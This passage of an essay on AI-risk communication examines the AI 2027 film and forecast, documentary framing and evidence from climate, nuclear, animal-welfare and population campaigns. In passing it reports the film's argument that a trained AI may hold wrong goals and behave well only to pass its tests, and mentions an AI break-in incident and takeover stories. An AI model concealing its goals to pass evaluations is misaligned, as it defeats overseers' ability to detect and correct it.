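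It also calls the scenario thoroughly researched without explaining how much the date depends on judgement. The scenario's published model extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version, to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of any length within 45 months, even if today's systems could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work instead of 15 minutes.

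A physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in June 2025, a month before the film came out. Lifland told AXRP that he accepted some of titotal's objections and changed the model, but still thought this kind of forecasting was valuable. He also said the authors used the model mainly to explain their reasoning and didn't derive the story's dates from it. A flaw in the model therefore doesn't refute the scenario, but the model also gives it little independent support.

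80,000 Hours acknowledged that people disagreed about the scenario. Its *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) told newsletter readers that the scenario was worth taking seriously even if they didn't accept all of it. In the film, the host says that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as the scenario describes, and several critics speak. But these caveats come after both endings, in the second half of the film. Viewers watched 29% of the film on average, so at most 58% of them could have reached even the halfway point.

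The best defence of the film is that its general message, that AGI could come soon and catch us unprepared, never depended on the 2027 date. Later forecasts support this. After a year of moving its dates later, AI Futures Project began to move them earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that real progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. A viewer who came away expecting trouble within a few years was closer to the truth than one who dismissed the film entirely.

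A viewer who came away expecting the story's events in 2027 was more confident of that date than the story's writers, whose own best guesses ranged from 2028 to the early 2030s. The video's makers could have prevented this by including those dates, which would have taken about five seconds.

The missing medians caused trouble for the authors too. In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and others reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast of doom. AI Futures Project complained that they had exaggerated the change by comparing his old most likely year with his new median, but admitted that it hadn't made the old medians prominent. Lifland thinks the scenario's name contributed to the fixation on one year. Kokotajlo has said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" is the only name he had favoured that would have been better in hindsight.

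### A story in place of an argument

Some critics object to the storytelling itself. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants AI safety taken seriously, called the scenario fiction rather than science and argued that it persuades through narrative techniques, not forecasting. He worried that stoking fear this way might harm the cause. Matt Reardon complained that the film didn't make an argument. Viewers can check an argument for false premises or bad inferences, but it is harder to say what would make a story wrong.

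Stories can also make unlikely events feel likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher figures, although two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine. A plot with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of happening as told, but every step may make it more convincing.

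The scenario needed a specific goal for its AI, and Lifland recalled giving the chosen one perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He includes such details because he thinks leaving them out would also mislead people. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. A forecaster who writes down the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, but the chance of at least one in two years is 52%, so a forecast with none is also more likely than not to be wrong.

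Reardon's complaint is only partly fair to the film. The film does argue that a trained AI may end up with the wrong goals and behave well only to pass its tests, like a job applicant who claims to love the company, and viewers can assess that reasoning. But for the 2027 date, the film relies mostly on how well Kokotajlo's earlier predictions turned out, so viewers can't assess why any of this should happen then.

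Defenders of storytelling usually reply that a story gets people to look further into the subject. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument, and that people who enter the field through AI 2027 probably have a clearer idea of what could go wrong. But he was disappointed by how little good work built on AI 2027, given the attention it got. Some readers wrote alternative scenarios, which he found less exciting than he had hoped.

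Titotal's critique is the best evidence for the reply. Titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but started checking the code because the story kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views. Corrections to the model then contributed to the two-year change in Lifland's median that summer. The story's popularity led to better evidence, but mainly for the few people who followed a long technical dispute.

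### Who gets to speak

A documentary can also mislead through its choice of speakers, even if each of them is honest. In *The AI Doc*, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people who fear catastrophe, people who expect abundance and the heads of AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. The film's trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

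The film includes plenty of disagreement, but critics question which disagreements it features. One objection is that its pessimists and optimists both assume AI will become enormously powerful, which makes the views of researchers who doubt this, or who care more about surveillance and working conditions today, look like a side issue. Another is that the film lets company heads present themselves as worried bystanders to a race they are running. In the film's defence, a father's question gives a general audience a way into the subject, and fewer people would agree to appear if the interviewer attacked every guest.

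Checking whether a competent person disputes, on screen, each claim that a film's conclusion depends on is a better test of whether persuasion has pushed out evidence than counting each side's minutes. In the AI 2027 film, one critic thinks the happy ending makes alignment look too easy, which is a reason for more alarm. Another thinks the public would never accept either ending, and others expect slower progress. The host then says that none of these experts doubts that a wild future is coming, and that they disagree only about when.

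The film chose whose views to present, and one of its main conclusions was that there seemed to be "no grand discovery, no fundamental challenge that needs to be solved" before AGI. But in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI's progress since then has made the film's position look stronger, but in July 2025 it was a minority view among those respondents, and viewers had no way of knowing that.

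A sentence giving the poll's result would have helped viewers more than a fifth critic, even if no film can include everyone and a poll about methods is dull. A sponsor that tells a creator which references to use, as in the offer Sabine Hossenfelder described, selects evidence in the same way, but viewers are even less likely to notice.

### When the audience changes the speaker

Communicators learn from their audiences and may change their beliefs as a result. William Brady and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people and found that those who got more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. In an experiment, E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes (1978) asked students to describe a man to somebody who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and their own opinions of the man later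 shifted the same way.

Nobody seems to have done similar research on people who make videos about AI risk. The anecdotes point in different directions:

- Spartz has moved away from covering the AI industry and towards stories about how AI could take over the world. He told the audience in Berkeley that such stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.
- Jeffrey Ladish tried out explanations on strangers in bars and airports, and found that they ignored jargon but wanted to hear more when he said we might all die. By his account he had thought so all along, so the response changed his words and not his belief.
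- After the AI 2027 film, some commenters called it too speculative. The next AI in Context film was about something that had really happened, and in the one after that the team tried to work real research into the story. The comments may not have been the reason, but an audience can push a channel towards evidence as well as away from it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are the clearest counterexample. They had become famous for a forecast date, but they kept publishing later dates while journalists mocked them for it, then moved the dates earlier again when the evidence changed. It probably helped that they were forecasters who had promised to track their accuracy. A creator who wanted the same protection could write down a probability of catastrophe and the reasons for it before each release, then check every year whether it had changed for reasons other than what did well on YouTube.

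### Why communicators use these methods anyway

People who defend emotional communication have three serious replies. The first is that the public has a right to know. If a large share of AI researchers give a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, people are entitled to hear about it in a form they will notice. A viewer who has never heard of the danger effectively gives it no chance. If 10% is about right, a sensational video that moves the viewer to 15% halves the error, but one that moves the viewer to 90% makes the error eight times its original size. The right to know is a good reason to get people's attention, but it doesn't justify leaving out how uncertain the experts are.

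Understatement misleads people too, so a calm tone is no more a sign of accuracy than a frightening one. In 2021 Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027, had a median forecast of around 2060 for transformative AI, partly because he assumed that people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates. The next year he admitted that he had badly underestimated AI's progress on two standard tests, and moved his median ten years earlier. Anyone who had softened a warning in 2021 to match his forecast would have made the public's beliefs less accurate.

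The remaining objection is that opponents won't hold back, so safety groups may lose if they answer slogans with detailed evidence. Industry-backed campaign groups call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of obstructing American progress. But symmetric methods reward money and skill rather than being right, and the AI industry has far more money than the safety groups. Alexander wrote that someone who relies only on such methods can at best hope "to win by coincidence". Safety groups therefore have a strategic reason to prefer contests in which evidence counts if they are right about the danger, and everyone else has a reason to want them to in case they are wrong. They can still use good lighting and music to get people to watch a sound argument.

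### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and others in the industry blamed incendiary talk from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

That post shows that its writer knew the book, which is weak evidence that the book caused the attack. Many thousands of people read it without attacking anyone. A better case would need evidence of what the attacker believed before reading the book, what else he had read, and whether he had threatened people before. The book proposes an international treaty, and a petrol bomb does nothing to bring one about. Altman signed the 2023 statement about extinction, so warning the public of the danger can't in itself be incitement.

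Communicators have to take the risk of violence seriously even if nearly everyone in their audience is peaceful, because a very rare reaction matters far more at the scale these groups now want. If, hypothetically, one viewer in 20 million would respond with violence, a talk to 200 people would carry almost no risk, but the organizers of a campaign that reached 100 million could expect five attackers.

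Communicators are responsible for the parts of a message that make violence more likely and that the warning doesn't need, such as presenting a few named executives as murderers, or telling people that death is certain and soon and that no law could prevent it. Stating uncertainty honestly is safer in this respect, because a person convinced of certain death may no longer see the peaceful options that are obvious to someone who believes there is a 15% chance of disaster and that Congress might act.

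Lehane's accusation is itself a symmetric method, because it would work equally well against the safety movement whether or not advanced AI is dangerous. OpenAI also benefits if people think of its critics as extremists. Neither Lehane's complaint nor Ronny Fernandez's decision to go ahead with his bootcamp is evidence of how likely another attack is.

### What would help, and what it would cost

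The easiest remedy is to state probabilities and dates, which takes a sentence or two. Communicators who fear that admitting uncertainty will destroy their credibility are probably too pessimistic. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust only slightly. Vague verbal hedges reduced it more. The number has to be meaningful, unlike Dean Ball's improvised 0.01%, and it has to come early enough for most viewers to hear it.

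Linking to sources takes perhaps an hour per video. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2020) found that Wikipedia readers clicked on a reference about once in every 300 page views, so the links probably do little for the typical viewer. They are still worth including because they help the few people who check. Titotal, for example, could criticize the AI 2027 model in detail because its code was public.

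Outside review takes days of experts' time, and its value depends heavily on who the reviewers are. AI 2027 had many reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, yet someone who hadn't been asked to review it found serious problems in its model after publication. Friendly experts tend to look for mistakes within the story. At least one reviewer should be someone who thinks the conclusion is wrong, and that person should be asked which omissions would make a fair-minded viewer feel cheated.

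AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* encouraged strangers to look for errors by offering $100 for each one they found, and at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds on an important forecast. A film-maker could make the same offer cheaply. Twenty errors would cost $2,000, just over 1% of what 80,000 Hours spent on its film. The offer would work best on the script, since correcting a finished film may mean reshooting part of it.

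Including an opponent requires another interview, slows the film somewhat, and can backfire. Derek Koehler (2016) gave people the exact numbers of experts on each side of various questions. Those who also read a comment from each side were worse at telling strong agreement from an even split. A film that gives one sceptic and one believer equal time may therefore suggest an even split where there isn't one. An opponent is most useful when they object to a particular step in the argument and the film states how many experts are on each side.

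Public corrections are easy to write but hard to get to the people who saw the original claim. AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword explaining that its authors had never been confident about 2027, but someone who saw the film in July 2025 has no reason to read it. Even people who see a correction often keep relying on the mistaken claim. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read about a warehouse fire and then told them that an early report of flammable materials in a closet was mistaken. Many still used the flammable materials to explain the fire. A creator can at least pin a correction above the comments and mention it in the next video, where many of the same viewers will hear it.

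## What other movements' outreach shows

Nobody seems to have surveyed viewers of an AI risk film a year after they saw it. Researchers have done this for climate films, and people who campaigned against nuclear weapons, pollution and factory farming have decades of experience that AI safety groups lack. These movements asked different things of their audiences, so some of their results apply to AI much better than others.

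### Climate films and how soon they wear off

In the 2004 Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and causes a sudden ice age. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned 301 people at a cinema in Norwich before and after they saw the film. Only 5% had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films. Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. But their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell slightly, from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

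Viewers left the film more worried about what it showed but less inclined to believe it. One of them complained a month later that he couldn't tell where the truth ended and Hollywood started, which weakened the film's effect on him. Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge similarly found that after the film, people wanted to spend more on cutting emissions but understood the science less well, according to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004). A dramatised forecast such as the AI 2027 film risks the same result if viewers can't tell which parts come from research.

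American viewers seemed to find the film more convincing. Leiserowitz, in his essay *The Day After Tomorrow*, reported that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. He allowed for differences in politics and background, but people who bought tickets may still have been more interested in the subject already. About 10% of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it raised concern nationally by only about one point.

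*An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary, made a factual argument and ended with a general call to act. Nolan's *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010) reports two studies that support the claim in its title, but according to The Conversation's *Ten years on*, a follow-up survey a month later found little change in behaviour. National polls are hard to interpret because concern was already rising. Gallup (2007) found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 36% to 41% in the year the film came out, after rising ten points in the two years before.

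The best evidence of what Gore's viewers did comes from sales records. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions, from one large seller. He compared places within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with places further away:

1. For most of the 25 months he studied, sales in the two groups of places followed similar patterns.
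2. In the two months after the film's release, sales near the cinemas rose by 50% relative to sales elsewhere.
3. By the third month the difference had returned to normal.
4. An offset usually covered one year, so people whom the film had converted should have bought another the next summer. Jacobsen found little sign that they did.

These purchases are much better evidence than asking people whether a film changed them, because the buyers spent about $100 each without knowing that anyone was studying them. But the 50% rise over two months was probably no more than about 450 extra purchases, going by the seller's average monthly sales.

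*Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications* (Howell, 2014) followed a film's audience for the longest time. The film, *The Age of Stupid* (2009), stars Pete Postlethwaite as a survivor in a ruined 2055 who asks why people didn't save themselves. Its makers said they wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists. Howell surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema just before and just after they saw it, then again after ten weeks and after 15 months, when 104 of them responded.

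Among those 104, the share who agreed that they could do something about climate change rose from 89% before the film to 94% just after it, then fell to 88% and finally 87%. Belief that it was worth lobbying politicians fell from 89% to 80% over the whole period. The film may not have caused that fall, since the disappointing Copenhagen climate summit took place during the study and Howell had no comparison group.

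Viewers' promises were a poor predictor of what they did. At ten weeks, twenty people said that because of the film they would not fly for their holidays that year. Eleven kept to this, and Howell calculated that ten would have done so if the promise had made no difference. People who had other reasons for deciding not to fly were much more likely to keep to their plans. Viewers' memories were also unreliable. After 15 months, many credited the film with habits they had earlier attributed to something else.

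About 87% of this audience were very concerned before the film began, so it could not raise their concern much. The same is probably true of many regular viewers of AI safety channels.

Albert (2023), an organisation that promotes sustainability in the British screen industry, reviewed studies of many kinds of climate programme and similarly found that concern is fairly easy to raise but changes in behaviour are usually short-lived. It also found that repeated exposure and a clear call to action help.

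This is less discouraging for AI groups than it sounds, because cutting emissions means driving or flying less for years, whereas a viewer can write to a lawmaker once, in five minutes. Brief motivation may be enough if the request comes while it lasts. Leiserowitz found that people looked for information about global warming from ten days before *The Day After Tomorrow* opened until 19 days after. Some organisations launched their websites on the day of release and missed the first week of interest. 80,000 Hours prepares a web page of next steps before each film, which fits this finding.

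Making a message more personal doesn't reliably help. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report, a letter from a stranger in 2050 or a letter that seemed to come from their own grown-up child. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policies or on whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus. They also made a better future seem less likely. More parents dropped out of the analysis in the letter groups than in the report group, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the results are relevant to anyone planning to move an audience by talking about its grandchildren.

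A movement's opponents can also use films to persuade people. In a study of 97 Austrian students described in The Psychologist, a film denying that humans cause global warming changed attitudes more than a film warning about it. The sample was small and the two films differed in many ways. Still, an industry-funded documentary could match AI in Context's use of lighting and music.

### Climate Outreach and the choice of messenger

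Climate Outreach, a British charity, starts by studying its audience. For its project Britain Talks Climate, researchers surveyed 10,385 people and sorted the public into seven groups by their values rather than by age or income. Climate Outreach then worked out what each group cared about and whom it trusted, and shared the results for free, along with advice and training. One group, the "Backbone Conservatives", took pride in specific British environmental successes but distrusted grand claims about leading the world. A campaigner would do better to have a farmer talk to them about a local example than to give a speech about saving the planet.

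Local councils and the UN's climate panel have used Climate Outreach's advice, which suggests that communicators find it useful but doesn't show that it changes anyone's mind.

A field experiment provides some support for the method. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) showed online videos about climate change to Republicans in two competitive US congressional districts for a month. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical Christian climate scientist and a former Republican congressman. Surveys of 1,600 people found that the campaign produced gains of several percentage points in Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and caused by humans. The videos combined suitable speakers with suitable arguments, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

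AI safety doesn't seem to have an equivalent of Climate Outreach. The Seismic Foundation comes closest with its research, but it recommends a particular political strategy, so groups that disagree with the strategy have less reason to trust its advice. An organisation that took no side on policy could serve both people worried about extinction and people worried about surveillance. It couldn't just reuse the seven climate groups, because people's views on climate may be a poor guide to their views on AI.

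Matching messages to audiences also makes it easier to tell different people different things. Campaigners can choose which true reason to emphasise to each audience, but they should be comfortable with every audience hearing what they told the others. The early effective altruists who discussed existential risk only with "hardcore members" would not have met that standard.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors slowly die. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, who wanted both superpowers to stop building nuclear weapons, expected it to win people over. As Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, they got advance copies, organised viewing parties and prepared speakers for local television. Conservatives expected mass hysteria. Jerry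 Falwell demanded equal airtime, and doctors cleared their diaries to treat distraught viewers.

Neither side got what it expected from *The Day After*. The telephone helplines received few calls. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the same evening, which left little time for other news to affect the answers. A George Washington University poll cited by Overpeck found no change in support for a nuclear freeze. Another poll found more support for President Reagan's nuclear policies afterwards.

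There are good reasons why the polls moved so little. As many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. The film showed in detail why nuclear war would be terrible, which hardly anyone disputed, but did not address whether the Soviets would cheat. Fear of war had also passed its peak. Powell found in a master's thesis that Americans' expectations of nuclear war were highest in 1982, the year before the broadcast.

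AI campaigners are in a similar position. Some men in Engagious's focus groups worried that China would face no limits, and another film about how AI could kill everyone won't reassure people like them. A film about how one country could check what another is doing might reassure them, although it would be harder to make exciting.

Polls about policy didn't capture some of the film's effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds after the broadcast, and people, especially those who had watched, were more likely to say they would do something to prevent it. But they felt less able to make a difference and were less keen to survive a nuclear war. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak credited the publicity,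 but Soviet negotiators also walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could have made people more pessimistic whether or not they had watched.

President Reagan watched the film at Camp David a month before it aired. In a diary entry reproduced by Angry Planet, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". In the following years he took a softer line towards Moscow, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the film contributed to this reversal. Intondi (2024), reviewing Craig's book *Apocalypse Television*, agrees and cites our survival as proof of the film's success, though we could also have survived if the film had made no difference.

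Reagan's own conclusion doesn't fit this theory well, because he wrote that the film made him want to do everything possible to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. He carried on sending missiles to Europe, and Overpeck reports that he sped up research on his planned missile shield. The director, Nicholas Meyer, had hoped the film would help remove Reagan from office, but Reagan won 49 states the next year. The historian Luc-André Brunet, in Brunet and Fryers's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023), thinks it would be an exaggeration to say the film changed the course of the Cold War, but counts it as one influence among many. That seems about right, since a film couldn't have given Reagan someone to make a deal with, as Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival did in 1985.

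A film can therefore frighten a president and still make him more committed to the policy its makers oppose. An AI company's chief executive or a defence minister could watch a film about superintelligence and decide that their side must build it first, as Karnofsky feared.

### How environmentalism became partisan

American environmentalism had support in both parties in the 1980s, but it is now one of the country's most partisan issues. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Jeffrey Heninger argues that this partisanship made laws harder to pass and led presidents to keep reversing their predecessors' decisions. The partisanship wasn't inevitable, since environmental policy remained less divisive in parts of Europe and East Asia.

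Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but concentrates on what activists could have done differently:

- They allied with Democrats, above all with Gore, without looking for rising Republicans as well. Heninger considers this the most important mistake.
- They assumed by the late 1990s that the damage was done, when it could still get much worse. As late as 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism.
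- Their allies proposed badly designed measures and lost, which gave opponents something to rally against. Examples are an energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, whose terms the whole Senate had already rejected.
- Their organisations took positions on unrelated issues to please political allies, so that anyone who disagreed about abortion had a reason to stay away.
- They moved from local problems, such as smog in Los Angeles, to a global one on which people simply followed their party.

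He thinks Gore could have made *An Inconvenient Truth* less divisive by sharing it with a Republican who supported climate policy, such as John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Research on news coverage supports part of this account. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) compared decades of climate reporting with opinion polls and found that scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after statements by prominent Democrats. Republican voters seem to have reacted against Democratic leaders at least as much as they followed Republican ones.

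Heninger warns against relying too heavily on one case, and another could make the opposite advice look wise. Abortion opponents allied closely with one party and eventually got the Supreme Court decision they wanted. AI also lacks the settled sides that energy had, because companies and investors disagree among themselves and some right-wing populists distrust Silicon Valley. Soares's appearance on Steve Bannon's show looks sensible by Heninger's standards, even if it puts off some people who liked him elsewhere.

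His advice about unrelated issues conflicts with the plan of Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to begin with jobs and children. A broad coalition brings in more people, but each new demand gives some of them a reason to leave. Campaigners can reduce this conflict by supporting a rule that several groups want for their own reasons, such as independent safety audits, without adopting the rest of each group's programme.

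A local campaign against a data centre can unite neighbours who vote for different parties. But if the company builds it in the next state instead, the residents have solved their own problem without reducing the risk from advanced AI.

### When a campaign succeeds and the aim suffers

Opposition to nuclear power shows how a movement can do more harm by succeeding than by failing. Environmentalists wanted clean air as well as safety from radiation, and in many places the practical alternative to a reactor was coal. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut about half its nuclear capacity. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that coal replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million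 deaths from air pollution worldwide by replacing fossil fuels.

Campaigners don't deserve all the blame. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because costs had risen and demand for electricity had slowed. The damage to the climate is also clearer in hindsight, since few people were thinking about climate change then, but it was already known that coal smoke harmed people's lungs.

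Films contributed to this too. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident, opened less than two weeks before the real accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. It gave people a story that fitted the news. The accident released little radiation and probably killed nobody, but many people were left with a different impression.

AI safety may already have its own example of outreach backfiring. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. The claim is plausible, though Altman enjoys teasing his critics and AI companies would surely have appeared without Yudkowsky. It also fits Karnofsky's worry about audiences who accept only half the message. Communicators should also ask what will replace the thing they stop.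 For example, a law that stopped the most cautious company but not its competitors could increase the danger.

### Documentaries about animals

Animal advocates have tested more carefully than most movements whether films change behaviour. Maya Mathur and colleagues (2021) ran three randomised experiments, of 217 to 574 people each, on a documentary that gave health, environmental and ethical reasons to eat less meat. Viewers said they intended to cut down. But when the researchers tried to prevent people from giving the answer they thought was wanted, the documentary did not reduce how much meat and other animal products people reported eating.

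Many earlier studies had found larger effects, perhaps because participants knew what the researchers hoped to hear. Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Mathur (2025) later combined 41 of the more rigorous trials, with about 87,000 participants and many different methods. On average, consumption fell by only 0.07 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th if consumption follows a bell curve. AI communicators who measure intentions immediately after a film should expect similarly exaggerated effects.

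Undercover footage may be better at changing institutions than diets. In 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released video of workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing cows too sick to stand. The plant's owner recalled 143 million pounds of beef, the largest beef recall in American history. Most people who saw the video probably went on eating beef, but regulators and supermarkets had a specific company to act against. Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk (2011) found that media attention to farm animal welfare also slightly reduced American demand for pork and poultry.

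Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, still considers the cost-effectiveness of documentaries and footage unclear. This uncertainty is hard to avoid because dividing the credit for a change is mostly guesswork. For example, a supermarket might change its suppliers after an investigator films a farm, a charity threatens to publicise the film, and several groups apply pressure for years.

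In AI, the closest equivalent to undercover footage is a record of what a system did, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It gives lawmakers a named company and a specific failure to ask about. The slaughterhouse video showed the harm that campaigners wanted to stop, but a record of an AI incident can't show extinction, so someone still has to argue that the small incident is evidence of the larger danger.

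### What failed warnings cost

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on *The Tonight Show*. Famines killed a few million people in that decade, far fewer than he had predicted. India, which he had nearly given up on, raised its wheat harvest from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 by planting new varieties and using more fertiliser.

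The worst harm from a mistaken warning may be what people do because they believe it. Ehrlich thought the United States should have helped India sterilise every man with three or more children. In 1976 the Indian government sterilised more than six million men, many of them under pressure. Officials, foundations and foreign lenders had promoted population control for years, so Ehrlich's book wasn't the only cause, but it helped make coercion seem reasonable. AI campaigners who support drastic measures should consider how those measures would look if the danger turned out to be much smaller than they expected.

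The damage to credibility is harder to measure. Ehrlich kept his position at Stanford and won major scientific prizes, but among people who doubted environmental warnings he became the standard example of why nobody should listen. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive within ten years, and he lost. Economists later calculated that he would have won in about 60% of the ten-year periods since 1900, but hardly anyone who tells the story mentions this. A forecaster who publicly names a date for AGI takes the same sort of risk.

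Weather warnings provide better data. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people followed advice less when there had been more false alarms. Adding the probability of bad weather to the forecast improved their trust and their decisions.

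Stating a probability helps because the forecast can still be reasonable if the disaster doesn't happen. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance should expect it not to happen nine times out of ten. Ehrlich had no such defense because he presented his forecast as certain, which was as much a mistake as the forecast itself.

Warnings about extinction are also hard to prove right. If one came true, nobody would be left to credit it, so the public record can contain only false warnings and warnings about dangers that people averted. These are often hard to tell apart. Programmers spent years fixing the Year 2000 computer bug, little went wrong, and many people decided that the fuss had been for nothing. If safety work prevents an AI disaster, some people will probably think that those who warned of it were foolish.

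AI has already had one small false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model because of the risk of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still mention the episode when a company calls a model dangerous. The public has become much more worried about AI anyway, so one early false alarm needn't ruin a cause if later events support it.

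The lessons from these movements rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Lesson | What it rests on | Main doubt about applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| A film can prompt a simple action for a few weeks | A natural experiment, by Jacobsen | Buying an offset doesn't depend on a politician responding |
| Viewers promise more than they do | Randomised experiments on meat, and Howell's surveys | A single email is easier than a new diet |
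| Speakers from the audience's own side can persuade sceptics | A field experiment with Republicans | AI divides the parties less than climate does |
| False alarms make people respond less, and probabilities help | Tornado records and a laboratory experiment | People hear weather warnings often enough to learn from them |
| Tying a cause to one party makes lasting laws harder | History, mainly of one movement in one country | Other movements have won through one party |
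| A campaign can win and still harm its own aim | History of nuclear power | Nobody knows what would replace a halted AI project |
| A film can change a leader's policy | Disputed history of *The Day After* | Reagan had many other reasons to change course |
| A neutral toolkit like Climate Outreach's would help AI safety | Analogy alone | Nobody has measured how much the original changed public opinion |
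| A missed date for AGI would discredit later warnings | Analogy alone, with *The Population Bomb* | Visible progress may matter more than old forecasts |
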